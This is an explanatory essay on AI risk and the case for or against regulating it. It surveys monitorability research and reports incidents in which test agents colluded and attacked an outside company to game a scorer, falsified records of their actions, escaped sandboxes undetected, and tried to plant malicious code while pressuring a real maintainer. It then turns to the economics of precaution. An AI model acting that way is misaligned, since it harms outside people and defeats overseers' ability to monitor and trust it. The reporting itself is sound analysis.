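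The history of false alarms does not show which class of technology AI should be compared with. Cruz chose consumer inventions because he thinks AI is "computer code developed by humans" and "not a murderous robot". Somebody who thinks AI systems might act against their developers' wishes will choose a different class. Each of them has decided what kind of thing AI is before counting the false alarms, and to defend that decision they would have to discuss how AI systems behave.

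## What is known about what AI systems do, and what is not

Cruz's 2024 statement that the existential dangers of AI were "all theoretical" was a claim about evidence. There is much more evidence now, but it still has large gaps. Lawmakers who say that too little is known to legislate rarely say what is unknown. They could mean how a model works inside, how it will behave in new conditions, or what its use will do to society. Researchers have made much more progress on some of these questions than on others. They can count how often a model misbehaves in a test without knowing why, and economists can measure how AI affects a company's output without knowing how the model works.

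### How a model works inside

A model's behavior comes from training, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and later rounds reward it for completing tasks. The developer can look up every number, but that doesn't reveal what they do together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers traced how one of the company's smaller models added 36 and 59. Some components estimated the rough size of the answer while others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model for its method, it instead described the school method of carrying the one. Their tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, on a model much weaker than those of late 2026.

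Developers therefore rely heavily on the chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. A person, or more often a second AI system, can read this text for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), this monitoring may become less effective if models come to rely on less transparent kinds of reasoning.

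AI systems do seem to be getting harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that many of the properties that oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI, a government body that tests frontier models before release, measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can't see reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

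This happened much sooner than specialists had forecast. Using data up to April 2026, one research team's median prediction was that models could exceed 7 minutes of unwritten reasoning by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same team estimated that Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, on tasks that went beyond math.

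AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, so about 16 percent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and asked it to escape, so the test measured its ability to escape, not its inclination to do so. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

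OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. The first stage of training is meant to improve prediction, so developers can't easily avoid this effect. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through written reasoning as they grow more capable. Google DeepMind, quoted in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave a more mixed account of its Gemini 4 Argon. Monitoring the model was "more challenging compared to past models", but its written reasoning remained "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

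### How a model behaves in new conditions

Testers can learn how a model behaves without being able to explain why, as long as the test resembles the situation they care about. In July 2026, both OpenAI and AISI found they had misjudged what would happen in their own tests.

The break-in at Hugging Face followed from a test in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened after the launch. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

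OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight, and the attack grew out of their search for a way to get a passing score anyway. The investigators think its main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

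The agents were trying to get a passing grade, which a skeptic can fairly say is far from trying to take over the world. But it is alarming that hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together for so small a reason. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The investigation had weaknesses. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable, and OpenAI had the right to redact the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

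In AISI's accident, the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network, with real internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and said this pushed the models toward more transgressive methods, Cyber Daily reported. The testers had also seen no need to forbid manipulating people, because they thought alignment training already prevented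 it.

To find out why the model did this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst case in simulation. They gave the model up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Given about four of them, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it returned to its task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

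The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 similar fictional scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The rate was 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1 percent or less for the remaining four, including Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

Anthropic may have largely fixed the problem within a few months. But its newer models wrote that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognize tests better. Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

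Serious misbehavior seems to be rare in Anthropic's own records. After learning that Claude models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents and no others as severe. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, so most gave a model no chance to break into anything. A fairer comparison uses the roughly 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which Anthropic initially thought a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents among them. AISI's rate of 9 in 43 is thousands of times higher, but it counts a wider range of misconduct and comes from an impossible task with an open connection. The risk depends on the conditions, and nobody has a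 complete list of which conditions are dangerous.

AISI has also tested for a more worrying behavior, sabotage of AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports no confirmed case among the four frontier models tested. Developers have released several more capable models since then.

### What AI does to society

The effects of AI on society are easier to observe, and so far some of them are smaller than people expected. By mid-November, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of these flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent, the French technology site Clubic reported in November, although AI could have helped them exploit a much larger share. This is only partly reassuring,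 because the number of exploited flaws still roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

The measured effects on productivity are also modest. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the past two years.

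These figures count against predictions of immediate economic upheaval, though new technologies can take a long time to affect productivity. Computers filled American offices in the 1980s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. The figures are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. A model could be too unreliable to raise a company's profits and still be very useful to a single skilled attacker, who can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

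### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In September, Hubinger feared AI systems that build better versions of themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines unusually closely whether that has begun. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

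Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*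 (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

AI systems do much worse when they have to come up with the ideas. In its October 2026 article *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

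*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another test of this ability. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people may judge an answer more harshly when it differs from their own.

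Epoch's results are compatible with METR's. A company can double its pace if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people decide which experiments are worth running. Runaway acceleration would probably require AI to make those decisions too, which it did not do in either test. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

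### The case that AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest scholarly case against catastrophic fears in "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will unfold over decades. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

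Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt the product are separate steps, and that adoption is slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reason. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

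The essay also separates intelligence from power. A very capable system can do great harm only if it can act on the world, and people decide what it may act on. Even if the system's alignment is imperfect, people can limit its permissions, audit and monitor it, and build in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the familiar story of an AI that causes a disaster by following an instruction too literally. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would withdraw it long before anybody put such a system in charge of something important.

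"AI as Normal Technology" opposes what it calls nonproliferation, or trying to keep powerful models in a few hands. It argues that this approach is hard to enforce, concentrates power, and leaves society exposed if one of those few companies fails. It prefers resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm from any source. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user plans to sell something or steal a password, so the essay favors putting more effort into the email filters that protect the recipient. It also calls for incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and government support for research that reduces uncertainty, so legislators who cite it as a reason to leave AI companies alone are misreading it.

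Members of the AI Futures Project, which had published "AI 2027", a scenario of runaway progress, that same April, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" that AI was already spreading faster than the essay acknowledged, because doctors, lawyers and programmers had begun to use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. In their own scenario, AI automates research inside a single company, so slow adoption elsewhere hardly matters. METR's findings at Anthropic give this reply some support, since the company is among the quickest adopters of the models it builds.

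The incidents of July 2026 test the essay's claims about control. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, tests exposed the misbehavior before anyone had given these systems control of something vital, and AISI tightened its security afterwards. But their paperclip argument depends on the assumption that good behavior in small matters predicts good behavior in large ones, which may not be true of a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test. OpenAI had also tried and failed to limit what its agents could reach. One could answer that its security was poor and that stronger controls would have worked, though Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers doubt better security alone would prevent similar incidents.

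Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their view more than changed it. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. That November, they and members of the AI 2027 team published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agreed on. Both sides considered alignment unsolved, opposed letting AI control critical systems, and wanted governments to be able to track what the industry was doing. They also agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. So a legislator who uses the essay to dismiss catastrophic risk is relying on a forecast that no such system will arrive soon. The post on open-ended AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter published in 2026, supports that forecast but covers only the agents of mid-2026.

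### Which uncertainties are shrinking

Researchers are learning a lot about how existing models behave in situations someone has thought to test. AISI can now compare models scenario by scenario and is beginning to identify causes. The Decoder reported AISI's view that cheating on tests is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", so developers should be able to reduce it. Researchers are also learning more about AI's social effects, though economists can measure these only after they happen. To track automation inside the AI companies, Epoch AI has listed more than sixty research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each.

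Knowledge of what happens inside AI models may be declining. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and by December UK AISI was measuring its decline. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. As models get better at recognizing tests, good test results become weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere. Nobody can yet experiment on a system far more capable than people, because none exists.

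The companies already know some of what Congress does not. Anthropic has the evidence that METR saw but could not publish. According to The Decoder, METR says outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to find out why agents misbehave. OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR part of that access in 2026, but they did so voluntarily and kept the right to redact what METR published.

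## Does not knowing argue for waiting?

With so much still unknown about advanced AI, a legislator can accept that the danger may be real and still oppose regulating it. Few members of Congress have spelled out the reasoning, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is, or which rules would make it safer.
2. A law written without that knowledge will probably be a bad one, and bad laws are costly.
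3. So Congress should not regulate advanced AI yet.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. If we don't know how dangerous AI is, the danger could be severe or slight, so both having a law and having none are risky. The argument also needs the premise that waiting will do little harm and that Congress will learn something from it in time to act. Supporters usually leave this premise unstated. With it the argument is good, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

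While Congress waits to learn more about AI, the companies keep developing it, and METR's findings suggest that at least one of them is speeding up. The technology Congress is trying to understand would therefore change in the meantime.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s by studying decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be irreversible and its future costs were uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

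Suppose that damming a valley would be worth 100 in the future, while preserving it would be worth either 0 or 180, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. A planner who waits to learn the value of preservation will get 100 half the time and 180 the other half, or 140 on average. Waiting therefore adds 40, and the planner should wait unless an early dam would bring in more than that in the meantime. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting, or quasi-option value.

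The gain from waiting comes entirely from learning. Fisher, Arrow's co-author, wrote in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) that if the decision maker did not learn by waiting, "nothing would be gained by postponing a decision". The OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, likewise counts this gain only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather information.

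Arrow, Fisher and Henry used the idea to argue for waiting before doing irreversible damage, such as cutting down a forest. A legislator who wants to wait before regulating AI is using the same theory to let AI development continue, so he has to show that the law, rather than the development, would be hard to undo.

Uncertainty is sometimes a reason to wait, because, as the OECD points out, the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A company that installs pollution controls can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Laws can also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. The Jones Act of 1920, which reserves shipping between US ports for American-built vessels, is still in force despite a century of complaints from economists. Congress controlled airline fares from 1938 and did not begin to free them until the late 1970s. However, Congress can write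 an expiry date into a law. It has no comparable way to take back an AI model once the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone may have copied them. If people lost control of a system more capable than themselves, they might never regain it.

Acting now and waiting both have irreversible consequences, so the theory favors neither until someone compares how large and how likely the two mistakes would be.

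### A worked example

Suppose that society loses *C* in total if Congress regulates advanced AI, and that the danger is real with probability *p*. If the danger is real and Congress waits, a disaster with harm *H* happens with probability *q* before anyone learns that the danger is real. If Congress learns this before a disaster happens, it regulates then, and society still loses *C*. If the danger is not real, society loses nothing by waiting.

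Acting now costs *C* for certain. Waiting costs, on average,

*p*(*qH* + (1 − *q*)*C*).

Waiting is the better choice when this is less than *C*, which works out as

*H*/*C* < (1 − *p* + *pq*)/(*pq*).

A legislator might think that there is one chance in ten that the danger is real (*p* = 0.1) and one chance in five that, if so, disaster will come before proof (*q* = 0.2). The limit is 46, so even though she takes the danger seriously, she should wait unless the disaster would cost more than 46 times as much as the rule. The limit rises to 451 if she lowers *q* to 0.02 because she expects plenty of warning, and falls to 19 if she raises *q* to 0.5. Two people can thus agree about how likely the danger is and still disagree about whether to act, because one expects more warning than the other.

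The cost of the rule can determine whether Congress should act now or wait. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. For a disaster on that scale, a rule costing $10 billion gives a ratio of 1,600, so Congress should act now at all three values of *q*. If the rule would cost $1 trillion, the ratio is only 16, and Congress should wait at all three.

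Extinction is harder to price, but US agencies value a saved life at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations. At that rate, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would cost about $4.4 quadrillion, or 4,400 times as much as even the trillion-dollar rule. A legislator would then have to put the chance that the danger is real and strikes before anyone can prove it (*pq*) below about one in 4,400 to prefer waiting. She may have good grounds for an estimate that low, but not knowing the odds doesn't justify it.

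### What the example leaves out

Several of the example's assumptions are plainly false, and they don't all favor the same side. In the table below, *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2 except where a changed assumption replaces them.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better while *H*/*C* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 46 |
| The early rule prevents only half of the disasters that would strike before the truth comes out | 92 |
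| Congress can repeal the rule if there was no danger, and so avoid three quarters of its cost | about 12 |
| Congress learns the truth but fails to act one time in four, and disaster follows | 23.5 |
| Waiting teaches nothing before disaster strikes | 10 |

The skeptics' best point is that a rule might not work. Congress doesn't know which rules would prevent a loss of control, and a rule that prevents one disaster in a hundred would need a ratio of 4,600 to justify it. A bad rule could even increase the danger, for instance by driving development to less careful companies. But this objection applies to particular rules, so someone who makes it should be willing to look at the rule in question.

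The possibility of repeal matters nearly as much in the other direction. In the original example, Congress bears all of *C* even if the danger proves imaginary, as if it could never repeal a law. An expiry date would make that outcome less likely, so a legislator who worries about being stuck with a mistake could seek one instead of voting no.

The example also assumes that Congress acts as soon as it learns the truth. In reality the evidence will be ambiguous, and members will disagree about it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was about as clear as a warning can be without serious harm, yet two months later House leaders were in no hurry to act.

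*C* should include the benefits that regulation would delay, which may be large. If a pause on AI delayed by one year a medicine that would save 100,000 Americans annually, it would cost $1.3 trillion at the agencies' valuation. By the same calculation, a duty to report accidents would cost almost nothing, because it would hardly delay the medicine.

If Congress would learn nothing by waiting, the limit drops to 1/*p*. Waiting then has no special advantage, and Congress only has to compare the cost of the rule with the average loss without it. This case is plausible, because if models keep getting better at recognizing when they are being tested, Congress might learn little from a few more years of good results.

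### Who should have to prove their case?

Legislators usually reason from a default rather than from probabilities, and they ask the other side to prove the default wrong. The two best-known defaults for new technology are permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is the leading advocate of permissionless innovation. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his view that people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. His argument owes much to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trial and error. Nobody could have designed a safe airplane or a safe operating room just by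 thinking about it beforehand. If regulators forbid a trial until somebody proves it will contain no errors, they also prevent people from learning how to avoid those errors.

This theory of learning explains why letting companies proceed would teach us something, which the bare appeal to ignorance does not. But trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. Thierer accepts this, and in his book *Permissionless Innovation* he allowed for some precaution where a technology threatens immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm. The AI warnings of September 2026 fail his test because they were mostly about systems that did not exist yet, so the harm was not immediate. They would keep failing it until such a system was close. Whether that leaves time to act is the same question as how large *q* is.

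Permissionless innovation can also require legislation. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025), Thierer complained to a House committee about more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. In September 2025, he told another House panel in *AI at a Crossroads* that Congress "needs to act promptly" on a national framework. A federal law that overrode state laws would be a large decision made under the same uncertainty, so a legislator who supports one can't consistently argue that too little is known to legislate.

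The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the declaration governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a modest claim, because it rejects only one excuse for delay, applies only to measures worth their cost, and does not require governments to ban anything.

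Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that these versions forbid everything, because every option carries risks. A ban on genetically modified crops guards against harm to the environment but may leave people hungry, so a principle that prohibits any serious risk prohibits both the crops and the ban. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives an answer only because they notice some of the risks and overlook others.

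Sunstein's criticism is a good reply to people who want to stop AI merely because no one can prove it safe, but it counts equally against the idea that waiting is the safe default. Congress runs a risk whether it passes a law or not. Sunstein still defended special care about catastrophes, and he thought it worth giving something up to keep options open when harm would be irreversible. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence and misuse the principle for protectionism, a concern Sen. Cruz would recognize.

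### Does the prospect of better science favor delay?

A legislator might reasonably think that if researchers will know much more in five years, Congress should wait until then to act. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) imagined a substance that people enjoy now and that may prove toxic later, with damage that grows as consumption accumulates. They compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects its scientists to learn more about it, and asked which should cut back sooner.

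Expecting to learn more has two opposing effects on a society's decision to act today. The society can respond more accurately later, which makes it better off and gives it less reason to sacrifice now ("learn then act"). But it will also let its future exposure depend on what scientists report, which makes its future more variable and gives it a reason to protect itself beforehand ("act then learn").

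Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Let *v*(*c*) be the value of consuming *c*. Risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how strongly people dislike a gamble. Prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much extra they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues proved that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible outcomes, the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention if *P* is greater than 2*A* and later prevention if *P* is less than 2*A*.

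Economists most often use the formula *v*(*c*) = *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), for which *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*c*. The condition then reduces to γ < 1, but Gollier and colleagues found estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. When γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes a logarithm and the prospect of learning makes no difference. Many models of climate policy used that value.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, much better information reduced early consumption from 10 units to 4, and to below 2 when people could not remove the accumulated substance faster than it decayed. But if the investment in prevention is irreversible, the result can be the opposite. In a later survey, Gollier and Treich judged that the intuition that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility has "a weak economic basis" because of such competing effects.

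This research counts equally against the rule that Congress should act early whenever science is uncertain and the rule that it should wait whenever science is improving. It also addresses a narrower question than legislators face, because it compares more prevention with less, and a risk can be worth some prevention now whether or not anyone expects to learn more.

### When the worst case dominates

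The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought that ignorance could be a reason for precaution. His 2009 paper "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" is about fat tails, probability distributions in which extreme outcomes are rare, but much less so than under a bell curve. If a loss ten times as large is only ten times less likely, each tenfold step adds the same amount to the average loss, so the average depends on where one stops counting. Weitzman argued that when people have to estimate a danger from little data, their uncertainty about the estimate fattens the tail. Under his assumptions about risk aversion, society would then give up almost anything to avoid the worst case, unless the analyst put a limit on how bad it could be.

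Weitzman listed a few other dangers that might belong in the same class as catastrophic climate change, including runaway computer systems. He also listed strangelets, hypothetical particles that some people feared the Large Hadron Collider would produce. Their inclusion shows the weakness of the approach. If a very bad outcome needs hardly any evidence to count, then every frightening story counts, including stories about what might happen without AI. Weitzman himself did not think the mathematics determined how much governments should spend.

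William Nordhaus, the economist who built the best-known model of climate policy, replied that the result holds only if people are strongly averse to risk, the tail is very fat, and society cannot learn and act in time. Without saying so, the legislators assume that the last condition is false and that society can learn and act in time. The extreme cases matter much less if Congress will get a warning and respond to it, but otherwise they may determine whether waiting is justified.

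### What economic models of AI recommend

Since 2023 several economists have built models of how fast society should move when AI might be dangerous. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that people learn as time passes. A new technology grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, after which some industries will be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes people slightly more confident that the technology is safe. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows.

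Their illustrative numbers are a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and damage of one to five times an industry's output. They also assume that half the industries cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. It takes this long because people learn so little from years without a disaster. By Bayes' rule, after 20 such years the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen only from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

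In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, because greater capability also means greater damage, and when growth is fast a short delay sacrifices little in the long run. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favors faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the harm, and that keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until it has a record of safety would help.

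The model does not account for learning from use, and the authors ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. They also model the use of AI across the economy, whereas a system might escape its developer's control before anyone has sold it. Skeptical legislators can't take much comfort from this, though, because "wait and learn" in the model means holding back the technology.

The economist Joshua Gans gives them better support. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) had pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover the harms of AI only by using it, and that they discover them sooner the more widely they use it.

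Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but may also do damage of 5 in each, that its regulator puts the chance of damage at 30 percent, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Adopting AI everywhere brings an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period, but it also shows whether AI is harmful. If it is, people stop using it. If it isn't, they keep using it and get the benefit again in the second period, a prospect worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63 today. The expected net gain is 0.13, so the regulator should allow AI everywhere at once, even though she expects a loss in the first period.

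If people can't stop using AI once they have adopted it, the same numbers give full adoption an expected loss of 0.95, and the best choice is not to adopt it at all. Gans includes this case and agrees that irreversibility restores a reason for precaution. He was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he associated catastrophe with a more general kind of AI than existed then. So his paper, which *Economic Policy* published in 2025, is a strong argument against delaying ordinary AI products but a weak one about loss of control. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That remedy also requires that the company can pay and that people survive to sue it.

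Regulators have a middle option between full release and none. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose that regulators first decide whether a system should go straight to the public or into a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. No one can scale it back down, and the company is more willing to take risks than society is. They prove that the regulator can get the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The regulator doesn't need to know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The two economists' earlier *Robust Technology Regulation*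 (2024) reached a similar answer, a fixed tax on risky research with a strict quota on experiments.

The theorem establishes what form a good rule takes but not how strict it should be, and a very high speed limit would hold nobody back. Koh and Sanguanmoo also give skeptics their best historical example. In 2023 prominent researchers and executives called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that in hindsight this "seems premature", because the stronger models that followed did no significant harm and taught people a great deal. That was a fair reading on June 2, 2026, the date of their paper. The attack on Hugging Face the next month doesn't refute them, since its harm was limited and investigators learned a lot from it, but it shows that such judgments can quickly become outdated.

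In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who must write the rules before knowing how well safety research works. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI without delaying any stage of development by more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without further safety work. A company devoting all its computing power to safety would need 2.9 months to halve that risk, so reaching the cap would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so the regulator can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

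In Gan's solution, the company does safety research first and then follows its original path. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for research that would have taken half of them a year earlier, and it can use the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises this way, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and the entire loss occurs in the first two years.

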